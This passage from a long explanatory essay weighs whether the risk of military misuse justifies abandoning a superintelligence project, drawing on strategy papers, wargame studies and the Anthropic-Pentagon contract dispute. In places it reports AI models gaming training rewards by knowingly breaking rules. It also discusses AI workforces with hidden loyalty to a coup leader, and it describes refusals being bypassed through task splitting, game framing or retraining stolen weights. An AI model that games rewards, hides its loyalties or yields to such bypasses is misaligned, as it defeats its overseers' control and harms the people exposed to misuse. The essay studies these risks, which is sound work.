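# Does the risk of military misuse justify abandoning a superintelligence project?

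## The question and the terms it needs

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field of thought. No such system exists, but several companies are trying to build one, and armed forces are already among their customers. The abilities that would make a superintelligence valuable in medicine or engineering would also make it valuable in war, espionage and policing. A project's leaders may therefore come to expect that an army, a security service or a head of government will use their work to cause grave harm, and must then decide whether to continue.

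Some people think the risk of military misuse is reason enough to stop a superintelligence project permanently. Opponents usually reply that a rival with fewer scruples would build the same thing a little later, so stopping would only give that rival the lead. The two sides disagree partly about morals and partly about facts, such as how much influence a company has over its military customers. They also disagree partly because "stopping" and "misuse" can each mean several things.

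### What counts as a superintelligence project

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper on the strategy of an international race, defines superintelligence in nearly the words used above. The term means more than "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A superintelligence would be far more capable than that, perhaps as far above people as people are above frogs or field mice. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), a book-length case against building such systems, adds that they could run hundreds of times faster than a person and displace whole companies or nations. Because present systems fall so far short of this, an army's use of a 2026 model that writes code better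 than most programmers shows at most what that army might want from something much stronger.

Recent US government usage has made the term "superintelligence" less clear. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The two terms have the same legal meaning for now, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition, but only Congress can put one into statute. The Pentagon's AI office has since become the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the change marks no technical milestone. ExecutiveGov's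 *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* quotes the head of that office as saying that its mission is to use "super intelligence" to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain". In that remark, "super intelligence" covers any AI the Pentagon runs.

A project is an organised effort by a company, a government or both to build superintelligence in the research sense. In late 2026 the best-known projects belong to American companies. In *AI #195*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were almost level on two general indices of ability in November. He also lists new models from Google and a new Qwen model from the Chinese firm Alibaba. The United States government is already a large customer of the American firms. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic,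 Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes in fields from logistics to "warfighting". Biddle (2026), who obtained the papers through a lawsuit, reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the prototypes became the basis of AI tools on the military's classified networks. People also move between the government and these companies. OpenAI's lead for national security strategy was deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government has also begun to supervise developers. A White House task force has given the leading ones until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that a proposed licensing law, requiring approval before any advanced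 model is released, would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

### Ways of stopping

Abandonment means ending a project for good. Refusing military customers or handing the project to someone else is not abandonment, because the project continues. For example, a company that closes its laboratory and sells the models, chips and staff contracts to a competitor has changed little except who owns the project.

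A pause is a halt with stated conditions for starting again. For example, on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait six weeks or more before starting to train its next flagship model at full scale. The first large run, planned for November, moved to January. According to UA.News's *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei wanted a higher standard of safety than the company had reached, moved engineers from capability work to safeguards, and said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. Smaller research runs continued, and nobody at Anthropic proposed abandoning the goal. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence might become, which would cap the result without ending the work.

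A moratorium is a halt that binds several projects or states at once, and it can end. Aguirre, for example, wants governments to cap the computing power used to train and run AI, enforced through the few firms that make the specialised chips, but he would let humanity reopen the question once it has the science and institutions to do so safely. The word "abandonment" is therefore best kept for one project stopping by itself, with no date for resuming. Abandonment is hard for a company. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*), and its leaders would have to explain to new shareholders why they were closing the most ambitious part of the business.

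### Five kinds of use

Military misuse occurs when armed forces, security services or those who command them use a project's results for aggression, unlawful killing, repression or the seizure of power. Much military use is not misuse under this definition. Cases of misuse differ in who holds the system and how they got it.

Lawful defence is not misuse. A state that uses a superintelligence to find holes in its own networks, or to repel an invasion, does what most people think armies are for. But misuse depends on means as well as cause, so a state that uses the system to kill civilians in a defensive war has still misused it. The same system serves both kinds of purpose, as present models already show. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a press report from August, officials at the National Security Agency argued that without Anthropic's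 Mythos model they would find it far harder to patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. The agency kept the model despite a Pentagon ban that grew out of a dispute over limits on use. At the same time, tests were under way to learn how well Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. A developer that supplies a model for patching a state's own networks has supplied most of what the state needs to break into foreign ones.

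Critics of military contracts are usually thinking of aggression by the project's own state. This is also the kind of misuse most open to dispute, because governments that start wars tend to call them defensive, and the facts that would settle the matter are often secret. A company's staff may have to judge a war without access to those facts while their product is being used in it.

Repression or a coup at home does not require a foreign enemy. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system strong enough to give a state the upper hand abroad would also give the few people who control it unprecedented power over their own country, probably more than democratic checks could contain. This applies to the United States as much as to any autocracy. Rendall and colleagues likewise object that an American monopoly, which some hope would protect freedom, could also empower dictators inside America.

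Theft is different because neither the developer's intentions nor its government's good character restrains the thief. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called "weights", and a foreign service or armed group that copies the file need not respect any contract. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make such copying harder, and that the company says it has dealt with more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. That figure suggests that the company has been diligent, but also that its systems gave attackers many possible ways in.

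The last case is use by the developer itself. The definition covers armed forces and those who command them, and a company with the only superintelligence could in effect command a force by directing cyberattacks or autonomous weapons without a general's approval. Aguirre allows that giant AI companies might effectively take over governments as easily as the reverse. A company that uses its system to seize power therefore falls under military misuse, while one that only exploits its customers does a different kind of wrong. A rule against accepting the Pentagon's money would not stop a developer from seizing power this way.

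### Two hard cases

An impenetrable missile defence designed by a superintelligence would protect cities without killing anyone. It would also remove every rival's nuclear deterrent, because rivals could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman say that, at present, the United States might win an all-out war with China but will not risk losing a major city to do so. A perfect shield would remove that risk. It is therefore one route to a decisive military advantage, a lead large enough for one state to defeat or disarm all others without ruinous retaliation. It is disputed whether such a shield is possible. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them.

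Under this definition, building the shield is not misuse. Misuse begins when its owner attacks, or threatens to attack, a state that can no longer retaliate. But the shield can cause a war before anyone misuses it. A rival that saw it coming might strike the data centres and chip factories behind it, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Katzke and Futerman think such a strike could be rational. In 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed on the aim of removing incentives for a nuclear first strike, and a one-sided shield would bring those incentives back even if its owner were peaceful. A full account of expected harm has to include grave military harm that involves no misuse, but it is better to count that harm separately than to stretch "misuse" until it includes self-defence.

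Surveillance that covers everyone can be repressive even when it is lawful, because a legislature can legalise repression, and many have. Whether it is repressive depends on its purpose and effects. A system that screened all orders of dangerous pathogens, under a court's supervision, would cover every buyer without repressing anyone. Reading every private message to find the government's critics would be repressive from the start, even if it were legal. A programme with a respectable purpose but total reach falls between these cases, and there are two objections to it. People who know that the state reads everything may censor themselves, so the harm can come before any arrest. Older police states also needed people to read the files, which limited how many citizens they could follow closely, and a superintelligence would remove that limit.

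General surveillance of a population should be presumed to be misuse unless it has a narrow purpose and independent control, while a missile shield doesn't warrant the same presumption. OpenAI's stated contract terms with the Pentagon, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, set a roughly similar limit. They rule out "mass domestic surveillance" whether or not it is legal, though the word "domestic" leaves foreigners unprotected.

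### Misuse is not loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can no longer stop it. Lists of dangers often include it alongside military misuse, but the two have opposite preconditions. A general who misuses a superintelligence must first get it to obey. Research that made such systems reliably obedient would therefore lower the risk of loss of control but could raise the risk of misuse, because the systems would also carry out harmful orders. Aguirre holds that many of the dangers remain even if developers solve this technical problem, which the field calls alignment. Katzke and Futerman describe a series of barriers facing a state that races to superintelligence. It must avoid a war with its rivals, then keep control of the system, and then survive the controlled system's effects on the state's own politics.

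In practice, the dangers of misuse and loss of control overlap. Projects are in a race when each goes faster or takes less care for fear that another will finish first. A government in a race may deploy a system before anyone knows how to restrain it. Rendall and colleagues point to present AI systems that knowingly break rules to get the rewards used in their training, which is evidence about today's models and at most a warning about stronger ones. If a military sends a system it cannot restrain to attack an enemy's networks, that misuse could lead to loss of control.

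The distinction matters because the two fears support different arguments for stopping. Someone who expects loss of control has a reason to stop every project, even one run by good people for peaceful purposes, whereas the argument from military misuse depends on who will hold the system and what they will want. Mowshowitz makes a third argument, close to the second, in *AI #197*, where he writes that a developer with no good plan for even an aligned superintelligence would be "kind of insane" to keep building one. His concern includes military use but extends to everything humanity might do with such a system.

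### The case for abandonment

The argument from military misuse needs four premises:

1. Armed forces, security services or those who command them could well put the project's results to grave misuse.
2. The developer could not prevent it.
3. Abandonment would lower the expected harm.
4. No less costly measure would lower it as much.

Supporters of the argument conclude from these premises that the leaders of the project should abandon it. "Could well" in the first premise means a serious chance. The argument needs no more than that, because a small probability of a very great harm can outweigh a large probability of a modest one. This comparison uses expected harm, which is the badness of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. The second premise concerns only the developer's own powers, such as contract terms, technical locks and the ability to withdraw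 the product. The fourth is wider, covering a pause and a moratorium as well as laws, audits and treaties that others would have to make. A reader may accept the first two premises and still reject the conclusion, because a danger that the developer cannot prevent might remain even if the developer disappeared.

The main reply is that others would build superintelligence anyway, which is an objection to the third premise. In the strongest version, the builder would be a rival project with weaker limits on use, weaker security or weaker safety work.

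Some simple arithmetic shows how much the reply has to establish. Take a project that would get there first. Let *p* be the chance that its superintelligence leads to grave misuse, and *q* the chance that a rival's would. Let *r* be the replacement rate, the share of cases in which a rival would build superintelligence if this project stopped. If the harm would be equally bad either way, the expected harm is proportional to *p* when the project continues and to *r* × *q* when it stops. Abandonment lowers the expected harm only if

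*r* × *q* < *p*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10 per cent and *r* is one half. If the rival is three times as dangerous, so that *q* is 30 per cent, abandonment raises the risk from 10 to 15 per cent. If *q* is 15 per cent, abandonment lowers the risk to 7.5 per cent. If the rival is only as dangerous as the project that withdrew, abandonment helps at any replacement rate below 100 per cent and changes nothing at 100 per cent. So the claim that someone else would do it can show that abandonment is pointless, but abandonment is harmful only if the rival is also more dangerous.

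Both halves of the reply are open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not clearly racing to superintelligence, and that much of the talk of a race comes from American firms and officials. The arithmetic also treats *q* and *r* as fixed, although one project's withdrawal might lead its rivals to slow down or speed up. Replaceability, meaning that someone else would do the work if a given person or project did not, may also matter less to someone who thinks taking part is wrong whatever others do.

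Even if all four premises hold, the argument is incomplete, because abandonment also gives up the project's benefits. Supporters hope superintelligence will cure all diseases, reverse ageing and provide new sources of energy, and a state may want the system for lawful defence. Aguirre argues that most of what people want is available from "Tool AI", systems that may be very capable but never combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He expects such tools to speed up medicine and science and to serve national defence. If he is right, abandonment gives up much less than it seems to, though armies could misuse powerful tools too.

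The replacement rate affects both the harms that abandoning a project would prevent and the benefits that would be lost. If a rival is nearly certain to build superintelligence anyway, the world loses few of the cures superintelligence could bring when one project withdraws. Someone who defends a project on the grounds that a rival would replace it therefore cannot also count all of those cures as losses from abandonment.

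## How superintelligence could become military power

A superintelligence would begin as software in a data centre. The first premise of the case for abandonment is that armed forces, or those who command them, could well misuse it gravely. That assumes somebody could use the software to conquer, kill or coerce. Most research on the subject is about whether superintelligence would let one state dominate all the others, but the premise requires much less. An army can commit aggression without being able to disarm Russia, and a security service can crush opposition at home even if its country cannot invade anyone. Still, the hope of dominance is a large part of why governments would want the system, and the objections to the claim that it would bring dominance help to show which lesser dangers are real.

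### What a decisive military advantage requires

The hard part of gaining a decisive military advantage is avoiding ruinous retaliation. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its army, so a state that has lost every battle can still ruin the winner if it keeps a few nuclear missiles.

Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a superintelligence to confer such an advantage. Military capability would have to increase very quickly, because a gradual rise would give rivals time to build their own systems or interfere with the leader's project. The system would also have to defeat existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones. They assume that both conditions hold in order to ask what would follow for a state that races. They take the idea seriously because influential people do, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom they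 quote as expecting "complete dominance" for whoever has the system. They do not try to show that either condition holds, so their paper is not evidence that a superintelligence could, for example, find nuclear-armed submarines.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that superintelligence could give one state a decisive military advantage. It uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for a state that can subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays intact, and "strategic monopoly" for one that has broken deterrence and has every rival at its mercy. Its main reason is that a superintelligence would speed up all later military research, whereas an ordinary new weapon adds only one capability. The paper compares the sole owner of a superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but the comparison is loose because the Spaniards also had smallpox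 and many local allies. It lists possible "superweapons", including exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices and ways to detect any submarine, but doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

The military advantage from superintelligence depends heavily on how far the leader can get ahead of its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that no single step in ability has to be decisive. On an imagined scale, a system at level 30 might overwhelm opponents at level 15 but lose to opponents at level 29 who have an army. Wide gaps could appear if AI systems took over AI research and each generation sped up the development of the next. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 experts what would happen once AI outperformed people at most tasks. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten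 times faster within five years. At ten times the ordinary pace, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress, and a two-year lead equals twenty. Armies do not always beat opponents whose equipment is five years older, but a twenty-year gap in sensors or missile guidance would be much harder to overcome.

The gap between the leader and its followers could also be small. If each addition of computing power and data brings less improvement than the last, the leader needs more resources to make further progress than followers need to catch up. Followers can also train their own systems on the leader's outputs, a practice called distillation. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a system that discovered more efficient training methods might escape these diminishing returns, at least for a while, and they leave open how large the gap would be.

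### From a design to a weapon

Faster weapons research is the most general of the proposed routes because it contributes to the others. A superintelligence would read the existing science, propose designs, test them in simulation and write the software that controls the finished weapon. This is all intellectual work, so it could run at machine speed. But somebody would still have to build prototypes, find out why they fail, equip factories, train units and rewrite commanders' plans for using the weapon.

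James Fearon, in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that even a brilliant idea for drone swarms would still need factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions, made by people who have conflicting interests and keep information to themselves. Making the new drones usable by a military would take thousands more decisions. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, reach a similar view from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies. They think it rather unlikely that any state will quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Robotics has also progressed slowly, which limits how fast anyone could automate the factories.

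Turning superintelligence into military power would take time, but nobody knows how much, because current procurement times reflect human engineers, peacetime budgets and review by many committees. Fearon suggests that the greatest military gain may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry radically more efficient, which he thinks depends more on government and society than on the AI. This offers little reassurance about misuse, because a government that can silence objectors would presumably face fewer delays.

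Biological weapons are a partial exception, since they need far less industry than aircraft or missiles. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups than about states, because states have reasons for restraint, including treaties, the fear of retaliation in kind and the difficulty of protecting their own population from infection. He acknowledges that advanced AI might help design highly targeted pathogens, which would weaken the restraint that comes from fear of infecting one's own population.

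Large autonomous forces are the route that depends most on industry. Drones are already cheap enough to use in great numbers, but an attack by thousands at once needs either thousands of operators or software that can coordinate them, choose targets and adapt as the enemy responds. A superintelligence could supply the software. The state would still have to make the drones and replace the ones it lost, though it would lose money instead of soldiers, which voters may tolerate for longer.

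Fearon notes that drones have already helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine stall Russian advances. He guesses that better surveillance and targeting would favour defenders on the whole, because attackers have to cross open ground. But he also expects that the first states to exploit these improvements could seize territory in some cases. A small country without its own drone industry could not rely on a general advantage for defenders to protect it.

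### Cyber operations

Breaking into computer networks requires almost no manufacturing, so the objection about production delays barely applies. The attacker finds an unknown weakness in the target's software, uses it to get in, spreads to other machines unnoticed, and waits. At a chosen moment, it can shut down a power grid, corrupt the data that air defences rely on, or cut commanders off from their units. Skilled people already do all this, but slowly and against a few targets at a time. A superintelligence could attack thousands of targets at once and keep looking for new weaknesses as defenders repaired the old ones.

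Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy all of a state's critical infrastructure, and class it as subnuclear because the victim would still have its missiles. Fearon concedes more about cyberattacks than about any other route to military power. He writes that if one side could find and remove every intruder in its own systems while disabling the enemy's communications and surveillance, its conventional forces would gain greatly, at least in the short run. He does not know whether that is realistic. If both sides had similar abilities, he expects the effect to favor peace slightly, because no general could be sure that his own equipment would work when needed.

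Damage to networks is often temporary, so an attacker who wanted to hold territory would have to follow up with troops or drones. But a cyberattack can be a grave misuse without any conquest. Shutting off a country's electricity and water in winter would kill civilians, and whoever ordered it might be able to hide their role. The main protection is for defenders to find the same weaknesses first, using systems of similar quality. Large states could probably get such systems, but poorer ones would depend on others being willing to supply them. The American tests of Anthropic's Mythos model against foreign networks show that there is already interest in using AI for cyberattacks.

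### Disarming a nuclear power

To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker must find its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons, then destroy them at nearly the same time. AI could help find them by combining data from satellites, underwater microphones and radar, each of which gives partial and unreliable signs of where a launcher might be. Machines have improved at this kind of task, which is called sensor fusion.

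Fearon objects that far too many things must go right. Suppose the target has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Even if the chance for each launcher rises to 99.9 per cent, there is still a nearly one in ten chance that at least one survives. Real failures would also be correlated, because one good decoy, or one mistaken belief about how submarines behave, could save many launchers at once.

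The attacker also could not rehearse a disarming strike in the way that an air traffic system is improved through daily use. The strike would happen once, against an enemy trying to deceive the attacker, so an AI's estimate that it would work could be badly wrong without anyone being able to tell. Fearon adds that some information does not exist for a machine to find. If a general picks the direction of an attack by tossing a coin in private, nobody can predict it before the order goes out.

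The defender can also deliberately make the attacker's problem harder. It can add decoys, keep bombers in the air or, if submarines could be tracked in the oceans, put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. It can protect its command network with air gaps, keeping computers physically disconnected from outside networks. Air gaps are not perfect, because Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached machines that had no internet connection. Fearon replies that a disabled command network would recover unless physical attacks or the overthrow of the government followed.

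A missile shield would have to detect each launch, separate warheads from decoys and hit every warhead, all within minutes. Hypersonic missiles that change course at random are harder to track, and decoys cost less than interceptors. Even a perfect shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia, apparently worried about American missile defences, has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself. A desperate state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy cities in advance. Ukraine has already smuggled attack drones deep into Russia to strike airfields.

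Enthusiasts can answer each countermeasure by supposing that a superintelligence would defeat it too. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. People who justify a project by the godlike power it would bring also give a reason to stop it. Fearon argues that if a superintelligence could do anything that physics allows, racing to get one would make little sense, because no system of accountability could be secure enough to trust even one's own government with it. The only rational course would be to destroy all such work everywhere.

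The point about untested plans is hard to answer, because greater intelligence does not supply data about a war that has never happened. It is less certain that countermeasures would arrive in time. A state can disperse its launchers in days but takes years to build submarines, and production delays slow defenders as well as attackers. Small arsenals are also more exposed than large ones. Against ten launchers, the same 99 per cent success rate gives a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all. Fearon thinks that even North Korea is quite safe from invasion if it places its weapons with reasonable care, but his case is more convincing for Russia or the United States.

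Nuclear deterrence, where it holds, protects the nine states that have nuclear weapons. The other 180-plus have at most an ally's promise to use such weapons on their behalf. Even nuclear powers may lose disputed territory. Fearon compares a conflict between them to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and few governments will accept much risk for a small island. A complete strategic monopoly still looks unlikely, at least against states with large arsenals. The objections to subnuclear dominance are much weaker, and it would be enough for aggression against most countries.

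### Would spies erase the lead?

A state that cannot match the leader's research may copy it instead. The Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union despite heavy security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which a developer at the top level could keep out a determined, well-funded state. In 2025 observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes would not have raised them to four or five. That judgement may be out of date, since at least one developer now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters, but complete security is hard to imagine while the staff have human weaknesses.

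Stealing the leader's model might not let a rival catch up. The rival would also need enough chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it. If the leader's system is improving itself quickly, a copy stolen a few months earlier may already be far behind. Espionage therefore makes a lasting monopoly less likely, but it does not ensure that rivals will have equally capable systems when a military advantage could be decisive.

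Espionage may not prevent misuse, because a successful theft gives a superintelligence to a second holder whom the developer did not choose. This may reduce the risk that one state dominates all the others while increasing the number of governments able to attack a weak neighbour or watch every citizen. Katzke and Futerman add that rivals might be tempted to attack a project that is too secure to steal from.

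### Control without soldiers' consent

None of Fearon's countermeasures protects people from their own government. Citizens have no missiles to hide in a lake, and a rival state's copy of the system does not protect them.

A leader who wants to seize power today needs many people to cooperate. Officers must pass on orders, soldiers must be willing to fire on their neighbours, and police, engineers and clerks must keep the country running afterwards. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn the intended victims, so plotters have to sound out supporters beforehand, and many plots presumably fail at that point or never begin. A force of machines that obeyed one person would remove the need for soldiers' cooperation, and AI that did the work of police analysts and civil servants would remove the need for theirs.

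Fearon quotes a warning from *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, that leaders of AI projects, heads of state or military officials might create an AI workforce "singularly loyal" to one person. The loyalty might be hard to detect, and the workforce might control armies of robots and drones. A secret loyalty is more troubling than an open one because the legislature could approve the purchase of such a system, and generals could come to depend on it, before anyone learned whom it served.

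Katzke and Futerman propose that a superintelligence follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders. This would restore something like the check that soldiers provide, if the principles were well chosen and nobody could tamper with them. But whoever trains the system decides what it will refuse, and those people might also be the ones best placed to plan a coup. A constitution also does not settle every disputed election or emergency decree in advance, and a machine that decided such disputes by itself would hold dangerous power.

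Production delays offer some protection against misuse at home, because no country yet has a robot army that could hold down its own cities, and building one would be hard to hide. But a coup may not need one at first. A president who controls the existing army could use the system to identify officers likely to resist, read their messages, and dismiss or arrest them before they could act together. Domestic repression and seizure of power seem to need the fewest technical breakthroughs of any kind of misuse, since they require neither a disarming strike nor a shield. Together with cyberattacks and wars against states without nuclear weapons, they are enough to support the first premise, which is only that there is a serious chance of grave misuse. Studies of weapons technology cannot settle how large that chance is, because it depends on who governs.

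### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how current AI systems behave when they play national leaders or advise them. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among fictional countries. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The newest experiments use stronger models and more careful designs.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other as the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally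 the program simulated an accident by replacing a choice with a more violent one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the accident rule caused the other two cases by pushing already extreme choices by GPT-5.2 up to the maximum. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

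GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between settings. In games without a deadline, it rarely went beyond threats and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won three quarters of its matches. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, which may explain part of the change. The samples are also small, and one deliberate all-out war in 21 games is too few to estimate reliably how often Gemini would choose it again. The finding still matters for testing military systems, because a model that looks restrained in one kind of crisis may behave differently in another.

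*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked many more questions, though each was independent of the others. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

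These rates are far below Payne's, probably in large part because the formats differed. His models had an opponent, a history of broken promises and a game to win, while Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation and always offered the option of doing nothing. The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The language can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game between two fictional countries in which nine models received the same history of earlier rounds and only the language differed. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

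Framing the decision as a game also affected the results of that last experiment. When researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, Claude Sonnet in particular. All nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's willingness to launch missiles in a game about a fictional mineral called "oranium" is weak evidence of what it would recommend to a real general staff, where it would see real intelligence and lawyers, allies and officers would debate its advice.

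Real commands also say that they keep people in charge of the decision. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel have promised in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in control, and point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. They think that weaker states losing ground might be the most tempted to automate. A more ordinary danger is that a model whose advice never includes concessions could narrow the options that reach a president, who would still make the final choice but might not notice what was missing.

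The simulations provide little evidence about superintelligence. A much stronger system might recognise more reliably when a concession would save its side, and its answers might not change with the language of the question. It might also be far better at winning the kind of contest Payne set up. Even a system with perfect judgement could be misused, because a ruler who wanted to conquer a neighbour could ask it how to do so with the least risk of nuclear war and receive an excellent answer.

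## Whether a developer can limit military use of its system

A developer that fears military misuse might continue its project but forbid the uses it objects to. The second premise of the case for abandonment is that such a ban would not work. The best evidence comes from a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over two uses of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Court papers from the two lawsuits that followed show in unusual detail what a developer still controls once a military has its model. Claude is far from a superintelligence, so the dispute is better evidence about contracts, law and computer networks than about how a much stronger system would behave.

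### What a developer controls

Most developers set limits through a contract and a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do. They can also add technical limits. Judge Rita Lin described the ones Anthropic uses in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company trains Claude to follow human values and intentions. On the commercial version, separate software also looks for harmful activity during use and can sometimes intervene.

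The version for national security customers, Claude Gov, has weaker controls. Its monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic sees neither the scores nor the prompts. Lin called the usage policy for the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit", because the company has no technical way to enforce it. Anthropic probably wouldn't find out that an officer had broken the terms on a classified network unless somebody told the company.

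A developer that runs a model on its own computers can screen requests, cut off a customer or change the model. Anthropic gives up these powers when it supplies national security systems. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, the company hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and then cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The company can refuse to supply the next model, which is a real loss to a customer when models improve every few months, but the customer can keep using the old one.

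Training a model to refuse is the only technical restraint that stays in place when the model is moved onto a classified network. A model that cannot check who is asking will refuse some people who have good reasons. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Users with bad intentions can sometimes get around refusals by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps or presenting it as a game, which was enough to overcome several models' refusal to discuss launching a nuclear strike. Anyone who holds the weights, including a thief, can also retrain the model until it stops refusing.

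Developers also loosen their own rules. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. No court or government ordered any of these changes. A limit that depends only on the beliefs of a company's current managers may not last if they are replaced or a war changes their minds.

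### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed a prototype contract with it in July 2025. Throughout this period, the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's terms as a security risk, although they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

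In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, over the next three months.

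Amodei gave a different reason for each prohibition. He thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. A better model might remove that objection. His objection to mass surveillance went beyond reliability. He argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency may lawfully hold or buy millions of separate records about where people go and what they read. Few laws were written with a machine in mind that could combine all these records into a file on every citizen. A promise to obey the law offers little protection against a practice that the law does not yet address. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

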